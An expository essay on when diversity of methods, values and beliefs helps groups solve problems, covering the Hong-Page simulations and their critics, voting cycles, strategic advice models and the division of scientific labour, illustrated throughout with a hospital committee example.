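### Randomness or coverage

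Thompson shows that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation either. If the highest point on the ring is out of reach from the second-highest, every agent who arrives at the second-highest gets stuck there, which violates the diversity condition. With 2,000 points and steps of at most 20, this happens on about 99% of rings. Grim and colleagues concede that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but they still regard it as the main evidence for Hong and Page's claim.

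Thompson suggests instead that randomness helped the random group in the simulation, as it helps many computer algorithms. She tested this by building groups of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. If diversity were responsible, these groups should have beaten the random ones, but every one of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The philosopher Daniel Singer responded in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, he showed that groups that are more diverse by some other measures clearly outperform random ones. A weakness of Hong and Page's measure is that it counts agents with the steps (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) as completely different from one another, because no two lists agree in any position, even though all three use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead looked at coverage,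 the number of available step sizes that a group has among its members. The groups they built to have as much coverage as possible significantly outperformed the random ones.

This answers Thompson's objection. Random selection helped because it happened to produce groups with many different methods, and choosing the methods on purpose works even better. Kuehn still thinks Thompson's discussion of randomisation has considerable value for theorists of democracy. Drawing people at random can be a sensible way to include a wide range of methods when nobody knows in advance which ones a problem will need.

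### When ability carries over to new problems

On Hong and Page's rings, the value of one point does not help predict the value of the next, so an agent who does well on one ring is no more likely than other agents to do well on a different ring. Grim and colleagues say such agents are better described as lucky than able, because an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

They tested this by making the rings smoother. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points given random values. On the smoother rings, some agents did consistently well. Nearly all of the best ones had a step of 1, which let them climb slopes, and on the smoothest rings they also had a step of 12, which let them jump over valleys. Once the smoothing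 factor passed 4, groups of the best agents began to beat random groups, but only by a little. At a factor of 6 they averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random groups averaged 0.756.

With a smoothing factor of 8, the random groups again did better than the groups of top performers when the agents' steps could be as long as 24. They also did better when the groups were larger, and when all the members searched at once from the same point and the group adopted the best result. In many respects, groups that mixed top performers with random agents did better than groups of either kind alone.

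Reijula and Kuorikoski make a similar criticism of the original model in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), calling its version of a problem "impoverished". Heuristics work by exploiting some pattern in a problem, and a random ring has no pattern. Reijula and Kuorikoski also found that ten random agents had all twelve step sizes between them in nearly half of cases and lacked more than two in only 13%, so the random group was close to trying every step size.

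A rough calculation supports them. The highest of *k* random numbers between 0 and 100 averages 100 − 100/(*k* + 1). The best agents' score of 92.56 is about what one would expect from the best of 12 randomly chosen points, and the random agents' score of 94.53 corresponds to about 17 points. The random group's advantage is equivalent to looking at about five more points.

Ability began to matter when Reijula and Kuorikoski added a pattern to the ring, a "stairway" of rising values that an agent could climb only with the right combination of steps. Groups of the best agents won when the groups were small and the stairway needed few different steps, while random groups had a slight advantage when the groups were large and the stairway needed many. Reijula and Kuorikoski also simulated an earlier model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a series of yes-or-no decisions, and found no systematic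 difference between the best agents and random ones.

In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) got a compatible answer from a different kind of simulation. Their agents decided which of two options was better by checking clues one at a time. Some agents, the experts, checked the most reliable clue first, and others checked the clues in random order. When the clues differed greatly in reliability, even a majority vote of 100 random-order agents was far less accurate than one expert. When the clues were about equally reliable, five or more random-order agents did better than any number of identical experts.

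Together, these simulations suggest that a group should look for varied methods when nobody knows which will work, and for ability when experience with similar problems is a good guide. The hospital committee probably needs both. Anyone who has written rotas will know many of the usual mistakes, but may have no experience of the fault causing the delays.

### One value function

In all these simulations, the members of a group agree on what counts as a better answer. Hong and Page give the example of designing a petrol engine, where the value of a design is its efficiency. Their agents may search in different ways, but they all search for the highest point of the same value function. The theorem therefore concerns cognitive diversity among people with the same goal, and it does not support the claim that groups benefit from diversity of values.

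The theorem assumes that everyone shares a value function, which limits where it applies. Landemore has used the theorem to argue for democracy. Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise this use in *Diversity and Democracy* because of how the model represents the best performers. Romaniega adds that a common value function may suit technical problems, but that political philosophers such as John Rawls and Gerald Gaus expect citizens to disagree about values. The assumption may fail even in science. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025) points out that models of scientific research commonly assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is, but real scientists may not.

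A member with unusual values might also bring an unusual method of searching, so the theorem does not show that different values are useless. In the model, though, only the method would help the group.

Without a shared objective, the committee may never settle on one of its twelve rotas. Suppose Ben still has step sizes of 4 and 5, but his preferences have changed so that he likes rota 11 best and rota 7 second best. Anna starts at rota 1 and gets stuck at rota 7, as before. Ben moves the group to rota 11. Anna moves it to rota 12 and then to rota 3, her favourite. Ben moves it back to rota 7 and then to rota 11, and the cycle repeats forever.

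Ben's different values did some good by Anna's standards, because they got her away from rota 7 and she then found rota 3. But she also found rota 3 when Ben shared her values, because he used different step sizes, and that time the group stayed there.

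## Different values when a group must settle on one answer

Anna and Ben never settle on a rota because either of them can move the group without the other's consent. A real committee would need some way to stop, such as voting, talking until everyone agrees, or advising a manager who then decides. Each of these methods can go wrong if the members want different outcomes. Some theorists nevertheless argue that groups gain from having members with different values, though not all of their arguments require the members' values to differ.

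According to political scientist Henry Farrell's review on Crooked Timber, *Scott E. Page, The Difference* (2007), Page argues in the third part of his book that conflicting fundamental preferences lead to political conflict, while differing instrumental preferences do much less harm. Page still thinks diversity is beneficial overall, even if it makes conflict more likely. Farrell answers that this depends on how a group weighs better solutions against the risk of conflict. A cautious group might prefer less diversity and accept worse results on average in return for more predictable ones.

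### Votes that go in circles

Suppose three members of the hospital committee must choose between opening a second assessment desk, creating a fast lane for the sickest patients, and adding staff at night. They rank the plans differently because they care about different things:

| Member | Cares most about | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | The average wait | Desk | Fast lane | Night staff |
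| Omar | The sickest patients | Fast lane | Night staff | Desk |
| Ruth | Equal care by day and night | Night staff | Desk | Fast lane |

Lena and Ruth prefer the desk to the fast lane, Lena and Omar prefer the fast lane to night staff, and Omar and Ruth prefer night staff to the desk. So each plan loses to another by two votes to one. Condorcet discovered both this kind of cycle and the jury theorem. If the committee votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

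Members can also gain by voting insincerely. If the first vote is between the desk and the fast lane, the desk wins and then loses to night staff, which is Lena's last choice. If Lena instead votes for the fast lane in the first round, although she prefers the desk, the fast lane wins both rounds and she gets her second choice. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Page also discusses, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a member for misrepresenting their preferences when there are more than two possible outcomes.

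Cycles need not be common. Three members can rank three plans in 216 ways, and only 12 of these, about 6%, produce a cycle. Cycles are impossible if the options lie along a line and every member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. For example, if Lena wants two extra nurses, Omar five and Ruth nine, five beats any other number. But when a group has to settle several issues together, cycles usually become possible again, and a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other.

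Differences of belief can also produce a cycle. Lena, Omar and Ruth might all want the lowest average wait but disagree about how many minutes each plan would save, and this could lead to the same rankings as in the table. They could then average their estimates for each plan, and the three averages would always form a consistent order, apart from ties. But if the members have different values, they have no common unit to average.

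### Discussion that stops too early

Landemore (2009) argues in *Democratic Reason* that democracies make good decisions because they include many ways of thinking. She treats voting mainly as a way to pool judgements and predictions, and only secondarily as a way to add up interests. She assumes that some decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on how the group reached them. Her examples of such standards include peace, economic development and low infant mortality.

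Her main example of successful deliberation comes from Wooster Square, a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers were attacking people on a bridge. The police posted a car nearby, but the muggings continued whenever it was away. Someone then suggested lighting the bridge. A technician warned that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights complicated, so another participant proposed solar lamps. The city's accountant said the city couldn't afford them, and someone else thought of asking for federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

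In Landemore's reconstruction, the participants had different knowledge and ways of thinking, but they all wanted a safer neighbourhood. She says diverse end goals would have harmed the effort. If some had cared more about cost and others about effectiveness, they might still have found a solution, but only after agreeing on how to weigh the two.

Stephen Stich, one of Landemore's critics, objects that political groups usually lack such agreement, and that her argument fails without it. His objection has five steps:

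1. Landemore relies on the Hong-Page theorem, which assumes that all members agree on which of two proposals is better.
2. Citizens have different values, so a proposal that one of them considers an improvement may seem worse to another.
3. Discussion can therefore stop at a proposal well short of the best, because the members can't agree on any change.
4. The earlier discussion stops, the more the result depends on how good the members' own proposals were.
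5. Experts start with better proposals, so a panel of experts gains an advantage over a more diverse assembly.

Suppose Lena and Omar must agree on every change to the emergency department's plan, and nobody can think of plan D until the group has tried plan C:

| Plan | Lena's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 85 | 55 |
| D | 90 | 90 |

Lena and Omar move from A to B, but Omar rejects C, so they never find D, which both would have liked best. If Omar had shared Lena's values, they would have gone on to C and then D. Two experts who started with a plan worth 75 to each and never improved it would do better than Lena and Omar by either standard. The experts might have conflicting values too, but they would get stuck at a better plan.

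In conversation with Stich, Landemore suggested that a divided group could vote to adopt one proposal provisionally and keep talking. This would work for Lena and Omar if they chose C. Stich replies that a group might choose the wrong proposal and never find the best one. To guard against this, it would have to remember every provisional choice it had made, so that it could go back and try the alternatives. In a later reply to her critics, Landemore defends setting aside fundamental differences of value, but reports that she has begun work on a model that includes them.

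Stich also asks whose values determine what counts as a better decision. Lena would say that moving from B to C improves the plan, while Omar would say it makes the plan worse. Both would consider a move from B to D an improvement, so Landemore's argument could still apply to problems of that kind. Citizens of liberal democracies broadly agree on some goals, such as peace, low unemployment and low crime. But governments often have to trade one goal for another, and people who share the same goals may weigh them differently.

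Members with the same values may also reject a good proposal because they misjudge its effects. Stich accepts that the theorem can tolerate small errors of this kind and that discussion may reduce them.

Ancell (2017), in *Democracy isn't that smart*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on differences of value. He argues that Hong and Page's own results suggest that some non-democratic procedures would make better decisions than democracy.

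### Advice from someone with different aims

A hospital can avoid both voting and the need for unanimity by letting one manager decide. But she still depends on people who know more than she does and may want something different. If she knows that a ward head exaggerates his need for staff, she will discount his requests, which gives him a reason to exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such requests can still convey.

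In the standard example of their model, an adviser knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. He sends the manager a message that she can't check and that carries no direct penalty for him, and she then chooses a number. Her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the true number. His loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the sum of the true number and *b*, his bias.

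Suppose a ward needs between 0 and 60 extra hours of staff time next week, and only the ward head knows how many. The manager wants to supply exactly what the ward needs, but the ward head always wants three hours more, a bias of 3/60, or 0.05. If the manager believed precise requests, the ward head would ask for 23 hours when the ward needed 20, so the manager can't take such requests literally.

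The manager can still believe him if his report is vague. Suppose he says only whether the need is low (0 to 8 hours), medium (8 to 28) or high (28 to 60), and the manager supplies the midpoint of that range, which is 4, 18 or 44 hours. If the ward needs exactly 8 hours, he wants 11, halfway between 4 and 18, so he is indifferent between saying "low" and "medium". If it needs less, he prefers the result of saying "low", and if it needs slightly more, he prefers the result of saying "medium". The same is true at 28 hours, where he wants 31, halfway between 18 and 44. He therefore has no reason to lie about the range.

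The general rule follows from these boundaries. Let *N* messages divide the line from 0 to 1 at the points *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, with *a*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and *a<sub>N</sub>* = 1. At each boundary *a<sub>i</sub>*, the adviser's ideal choice must be halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side:

*a<sub>i</sub>* + *b* = (*a*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + 2*a<sub>i</sub>* + *a*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) / 4

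Rearranging this shows that each range is longer than the one before it by 4*b*, which is 12 hours in the example. The lengths of all the ranges add up to *Na*<sub>1</sub> + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. Since the first range must have some length, *N* messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

The table shows the largest possible number of messages for several levels of bias. The last column gives the share of the manager's expected squared error that the advice removes, compared with having no advice:

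| Bias | Extra hours the ward head wants | Most messages he can credibly send | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 6 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 12 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 15 | 1 | 0% |

With a bias of 0.25, the ward head can send only one credible message, which tells the manager nothing. She does no better than she would without him, even though he may know the exact number. These figures are the best the two can achieve. They could do worse, because the manager might ignore all his messages, and he would then have no reason to make them informative.

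The ward head also loses from this. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel prove that, before the adviser learns the true number, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages. They also prove that the manager's expected result improves as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such patterns of communication exist and supplied a corrected proof.

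Real people are somewhat more honest and more trusting than the model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which advisers' messages revealed more than the theory predicts, and recipients relied on them more. Average payoffs were still very close to the theoretical ones.

### Two advisers who want opposite things

A manager who can't find an impartial adviser might consult two biased ones. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a case in which both advisers know the true state of affairs and speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the manager should consult only the less biased one, because adding the other doesn't help, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

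The hospital manager might hear first from the ward head, who wants more hours than the ward needs, and then from a finance officer, who wants fewer. The finance officer has a reason to expose any exaggeration, whereas a second ward head with the same bias might let it pass. But the finance officer also has a reason to dispute an honest figure, so the manager can't believe every objection. She never learns everything from a single round of advice. In the published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan show that she may learn everything from a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other.

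Consulting experts with different biases doesn't always help. Krishna and Morgan find that a "cabinet of extremists is of no value", even if the extremists disagree with each other. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, Karakoç (2022) considers partly informed experts whose biases may be moderate or extreme, when the decision maker can't tell which. If she is worried enough about extreme advice, she may do better to consult one expert than two.

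Opposed aims help here, but they solve a problem that differences in values created. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser who wanted exactly what the manager wants could simply tell her the number. A hospital with one such adviser would not need to balance the ward head against the finance officer. The argument supports recruiting someone with the opposite bias only if the group already depends on biased people and can't replace them or change what they want.

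The advisers' aims also don't have to come from their deepest values. The models depend only on what each adviser gains or loses from the decision. A manager could create opposed aims by rewarding one analyst for each staff hour the manager approves and another for each hour the manager refuses. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case have opposed aims, though they may privately agree about which side should win. Merely telling two people to take different sides would work less well, because neither would lose anything by letting the other's mistakes pass.

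### Disagreement as a reason to look for evidence

The ward head knew the true number from the start, but often someone has to find it out. People who disagree with the manager may work harder to do so because they expect the evidence to change her mind. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik developed this argument for an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences but has different beliefs.

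A simplified calculation shows why beliefs matter here. Suppose the manager expects the ward to need 30 extra hours, and her uncertainty has a variance of 100. An adviser, who is just as uncertain, can investigate and show her the exact number. Without that evidence she will supply 30 hours. The adviser's expected loss is again the squared distance between what she supplies and what he wants:

| Adviser | Expected loss without evidence | Expected loss with evidence | Gain from investigating |
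|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the manager | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Expects a need of 40 hours | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wants 10 hours more than the ward needs | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The adviser who expects a need of 40 hours thinks the manager is mistaken and that the evidence would correct her, so he has twice as much to gain from investigating. The adviser with different aims also dislikes the manager's current plan, but he shares her expectations, so he doesn't expect the evidence, on average, to move her in his direction. In this example, only the difference in belief strengthens the motive to investigate.

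Disagreement has a drawback even when it concerns only beliefs. If the adviser can hide what he finds, he may show the manager only the evidence that supports his own view. Che and Kartik conclude that she must weigh an adviser who looks harder against one who reveals more, but that she should still choose someone who disagrees with her somewhat.

Different aims can instead reduce how much an adviser learns. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) analyses a biased adviser who decides how closely to study a question before reporting on it. If he can always study it in less detail, and doing so takes less effort, he will tell the decision maker everything he knows, because he would not put effort into learning something he intended to hide. The ward head in this situation might find out only whether the number of hours he needs is low, medium or high, so even an honest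 report would be of little help to the manager.

A manager who wants more evidence therefore has better options than choosing an adviser with different values. She could choose one who wants the same outcome but doubts her forecast, or pay for useful evidence directly.

### Assumptions that nobody questions

Advisers in these models know the question and what would count as evidence. But a group may also go wrong because all its members share an assumption they have never noticed. In *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023) credit the philosopher Helen Longino with arguing that diversity helps scientists reduce the effects of such biases, and that the criticism it produces makes scientific knowledge more objective.

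Longino gives the example of chipped stones left behind by early humans. Some anthropologists, who believed that hunting by men had driven human evolution, interpreted the stones as hunting tools. Others, who thought that gathering by women had been more important, interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. No one could tell from the stones alone which account was right, because each side used a background assumption to connect them to its theory. If every anthropologist had shared the first group's assumption, the stones would have seemed plain evidence for hunting.

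Longino thinks that, besides having different values, people must have the chance to criticise one another, respond to the criticism they receive, and share some standards for judging evidence. Her argument therefore combines different social values with a partly shared standard of success. For example, two anthropologists could disagree about the proper roles of men and women and still both want to know what early humans ate. Rolin and colleagues note that critical exchanges are more likely to improve research when members have roughly equal intellectual authority.

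The assumption about hunting was a claim of fact, so someone with the same values as most anthropologists could have questioned it, perhaps a researcher who had lived with people who get much of their food from plants. A group might also appoint a critic to look for weak assumptions. This works well for assumptions the critic notices, but a critic with the same background as everyone else may overlook the same ones they do.

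Different values may lead people to question assumptions that nobody would have thought to put on a list. Researchers who object to a theory's view of women, for example, have a reason to examine evidence that others accept without much thought. Once they have identified an assumption, their colleagues can test it whatever their own values are, so the group doesn't need different values to correct a mistake.

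Some of the benefit of diversity may not depend on differences of opinion. Rolin and colleagues describe an argument by Steel and co-workers that socially mixed groups can perform better even if their members think alike and share the same values. People who merely expect disagreement may process information more carefully and spend longer explaining their views.

Critics with other aims can also mislead a community. Rolin and colleagues warn that industries and political groups may exploit a diversity of views to suggest that scientists have not reached agreement when they have. A company that wants to keep selling a harmful product can fund objections that researchers have already answered. Longino's requirement that critics respond to others gives the community a reason to stop listening to people who only repeat themselves.

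### Whether values decide what people notice

The strict separation between values and ways of thinking may be a mistake. Muldoon (2018), in *The Paradox of Diversity*, counts political ideology, along with gender, religion and language, as an important source of differences in how people see the world. The philosopher Gerald Gaus defines a person's perspective on a society to include both the standards by which they judge it and the features they consider relevant.

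A member of the hospital committee who cares a lot about privacy might notice that patients have to describe their symptoms within earshot of the queue. Some patients leave out embarrassing details, so nurses have to repeat the assessment later. The other members want only shorter waits and had never thought about where patients stand. They can now shorten the waits by moving the desk, even if they don't care about privacy for its own sake.

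Page makes a similar argument in *The Difference*. People tend to learn the skills that help them get what they want, so different fundamental preferences can lead to different perspectives and heuristics. He accepts that these differences in preference do direct harm when a group has to choose, but thinks they also help indirectly, by giving the group more ways to solve its problems. According to Farrell's review, Page uses this trade-off to help explain why studies of diverse teams have had mixed results.

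Muldoon treats religion, politics and the rest as mechanisms that generate perspectives, and says he is interested in the perspectives, however they arise. A former patient who cared no more than most people about privacy might have noticed the problem at the desk. A committee member whom the manager had sent to stand in the queue might have noticed it too, though the manager would have had to know where to send them.

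Muldoon objects to making people more alike to avoid the problems diversity causes. The political scientist Robert Putnam found that people in more diverse places tend to trust their neighbours less, and proposed that they build a broader shared identity, a new "we". Muldoon replies that the benefits of diversity come partly from the discomfort it causes, and that a new "we" would remove the differences in perspective that produce those benefits.

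His objection is weaker against a shared objective for a particular task. The people who discussed the bridge in Wooster Square agreed on what they wanted without becoming alike. The engineer still knew about the high-voltage system, and the accountant still knew the budget. They didn't have to agree about religion or national politics, because neither affected whether a lamp would make the bridge safer.

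Gaus thinks the conflict is harder to escape when people are deciding what kind of society to build. More varied perspectives make it more likely that someone will discover a better arrangement, but they also make people agree less about what would make an arrangement better. People can't easily settle on a shared objective first, because they disagree about what it should be.

A committee with a narrower task can ask people with many different values to propose and criticise plans, then let a smaller group choose by a standard agreed in advance. The privacy advocate could point out the problem at the desk without having a vote on how to fix it. Advisers would still have a reason to slant their reports to favour their own aims, as the ward head did, so the arrangement works best for contributions that others can check. The committee can check the privacy problem by sending someone to stand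 in the queue and listen, but it may have no way to verify a ward head's private estimate of how many hours he needs.

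## Different passions: how a community spreads its effort

A hospital committee has to settle on one rota, but researchers who study waiting times can each follow a different idea. If one idea fails, another may work, and everyone can then adopt it. Such a community needs a way to spread its members across the possible approaches. Their different interests could do this, but so could a director's orders or competition for a prize.

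### Weighing the same standards differently

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Thomas Kuhn argues that science benefits when reasonable scientists disagree about which theory to choose. He lists five standards they share: a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in new findings. These standards are imprecise and often conflict.

In the late eighteenth century, for example, chemists had to choose between the new oxygen theory of burning and the older phlogiston theory, in which burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than their ores. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so chemists had to decide which area mattered more, and they could disagree without breaking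 any rule.

Kuhn thinks this looseness helps a community spread its risk. Most new theories fail, and even successful ones often begin with little evidence. If all scientists chose by one exact rule, they would all switch theories at once. With a lenient rule they would keep abandoning good theories for bad ones, and with a strict rule nobody would develop a new theory far enough to test it. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Someone had to prefer it for other reasons first, such as its simpler explanation of the planets' apparent backward motion.

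Kuhn calls his five standards values, but the chemists who disagreed about them wanted the same thing, a correct account of burning. A chemist who prefers simple theories because they are more likely to be true wants simplicity only as a means to truth. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling these standards "values" because the word suggests that scientists choose them freely and can agree to disagree.

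In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that science depends on "intellectual passions". Scientists could collect true facts forever, but nearly all of them would be trivial. A sense that some question is beautiful or profound guides them to the few worth pursuing, long before they can prove they chose well. It also keeps them working when they have no results. If different scientists find different questions beautiful, they will work on different problems without anyone telling them to.

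### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled Kuhn's problem mathematically. He imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 an experiment lowered the support for the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had followed the evidence, all would have worked on phlogiston that morning and on oxygen soon afterwards. Each would have acted reasonably, but the whole community would have worked on one theory when the two had almost equal support. A "philosopher-monarch" able to assign chemists to theories would have kept some working on each.

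Scientists can believe one theory and work on another, but Kitcher argues that if they care only about reaching true beliefs themselves, they have no reason to develop a theory they think is probably false. Working on such a theory makes sense only when scientists consider what everyone else is working on.

An invented example shows how much a community can gain. Ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule, and they have two methods. If *n* of them use the first method, it succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>). If *n* use the second, it succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>). Even an unlimited number of workers could not raise these chances above 0.7 and 0.4, and each extra worker closes half of the remaining gap. The methods succeed or fail independently, so the community fails only if both do:

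| Researchers on the first method | Researchers on the second | Chance the first works | Chance the second works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.699 | 0 | 0.699 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.200 | 0.759 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.697 | 0.300 | 0.788 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 0.801 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.689 | 0.375 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.678 | 0.388 | 0.803 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

A researcher who judges by the evidence alone will pick the first method, which gives a lone worker a 35% chance of success instead of 20%. If all ten researchers do this, the community's chance of success is about 70%. The tenth person adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, but would add six points by moving to the second method. The best division is six people on the first method and four on the second, which gives the community a chance of about 81%.

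Kitcher works out a similar case in which the two methods cannot both succeed. He writes *N* for the number of researchers, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the limits of the two methods, and *k* for how quickly extra workers help. The community should keep adding people to the first method until one more would add as much to the second. This happens when the number on the first method is

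*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*

Dividing the work is therefore best whenever ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub> is less than *kN*. That is more likely when the community is large, when adding workers quickly improves a method's chances, or when the two methods are almost equally promising. In the invented example, two researchers should both use the first method, but a third should start on the second.

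Kitcher then asks how a community without a monarch could reach a good division, and suggests that selfish motives might be enough. Suppose the ten researchers care only about a prize, which goes to a randomly chosen member of the team whose method works. If both methods work, each team is equally likely to have finished first. When all ten use the first method, each has about a 7% chance of winning, but anyone who switches alone has a 13% chance. People will keep switching until seven use the first method and three the second, and then nobody can gain by moving. The community's chance of success is now 0.801, almost the best possible, although none of its members especially likes the second method.

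Prize-seekers don't always spread out so well. Some methods achieve little until they have enough workers, so someone who switches alone gains nothing. A large community can therefore get stuck with everyone on the same method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could solve this by moving their whole staff at once. He also says that perseverance, personal loyalties and devotion to political causes might keep people on a neglected method. He leaves differences of talent and interest out of his calculations.

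### Credit for being first

Scientists usually compete for recognition, and most of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Sociologists call this the priority rule. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule helps to divide scientists among research programmes in a way that benefits society, even though it looks unfair to a team that finishes a week late after equally good work.

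Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains the argument by comparing the priority rule, which rewards only the first success, with a scheme that rewards every programme for its expected value. Scientists spread across programmes under both, but more of them join the stronger programme under the priority rule. In the invented example, a researcher using the second method might find the structure after the first team has already published it. This late success would earn nothing under the priority rule, which makes the second method less attractive. Strevens thinks this is right, since society gains nothing from discovering the same structure twice.

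In practice, scientists who finish second get more credit than Kitcher supposes. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races to determine the structures of proteins. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If latecomers keep most of the credit, they lose less by working on a crowded method and have less reason to leave it.

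Romero also objects that Strevens assumes that the first discovery is sound. When a large group of scientists repeated published psychology experiments, only about 39% of the findings held up. The company Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. Because the priority rule gives little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, it may spread scientists over new projects and leave too few to check the results. A scientist with a passion for checking other people's work would help fill this gap, but so would a funder who paid for the checking. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself later examined several ways the rule can misdirect scientists.

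### Exploring an unknown landscape

The researchers in Kitcher's model know from the start which methods exist and how promising they are. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulate scientists who have to find this out. The model represents a research topic as a map on which each patch is an approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The patch's height represents how significant the findings from that approach would be. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and discover the hills by moving around the map or by watching others.

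Weisberg and Muldoon compare three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else. They walk forward while the ground rises, and if it falls they step back and turn in a random direction. "Followers" are drawn to approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Groups of only followers did worse than groups of only controls, and groups of only mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that a mixture is ideal in many fields.

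These results give only limited support to the idea that scientists need different passions. The mavericks all follow the same rule, and they spread out because it makes each one respond to where the others have been. Every scientist in the simulation also judges significance in the same way, which Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge is a simplification.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks the simulation undervalues the mixture. In *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, Thoma (2013) distinguishes explorers, who look for new areas, from extractors, who work through areas others have found. In the version published in 2015, Thoma attributes the result that everyone should be a maverick to implausible modelling choices, such as allowing scientists to move only to a neighbouring patch. In Thoma's own model, a community gains from having both types if they can change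 projects fairly easily and know enough about one another's work.

J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson make a second, stronger criticism in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They trace Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions to errors and argue that Weisberg and Muldoon have not shown any benefit from dividing labour. They also find that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that learning from others may not help when the landscape is complicated. The value of mixing research styles therefore depends heavily on how the modeller designs the landscape and what the scientists can do on it.

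### Keeping rival ideas alive long enough

A community that has divided its effort among rival ideas may settle on one too soon. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach ulcers came from excess acid or from bacteria. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters continued that research, and by 1984 Marshall and Warren had evidence that bacteria were responsible.

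The philosopher Kevin Zollman analysed this danger in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists choose whichever of two treatments currently looks better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. Once everyone has abandoned a treatment, it produces no more evidence, so a run of bad luck at the start can lead them to reject the better treatment permanently.

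Suppose four clinics each test a new treatment on three patients. It cures 60% of patients and the usual treatment cures 50%, but the doctors don't know the new treatment's cure rate. They will abandon it if it cures fewer than half of the patients whose results they see. If the clinics pool their twelve results, there is a 16% chance that all of them will abandon the better treatment. If each clinic sees only its own results, each has a 35% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all four do is only 1.5%.

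Diversity has to last long enough for each option to get a fair test, but the clinics can't stay apart indefinitely. On average, about a third of them will have gone back to the worse treatment, and they will keep using it until they hear from the others. Zollman similarly found that communities that shared fewer results took longer to agree but were more often right. Strong initial opinions also helped, because stubborn scientists kept testing an option after others had lost faith in it. But combining sparse communication with strong opinions was harmful, because the community then disagreed for too long.

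In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) examined where different members should sit in a network. They placed 100 simulated agents in a ring, where each could see two neighbours on each side. In each round, an agent copied a neighbour that had a better solution. If no neighbour did, it tried a small change to its own.

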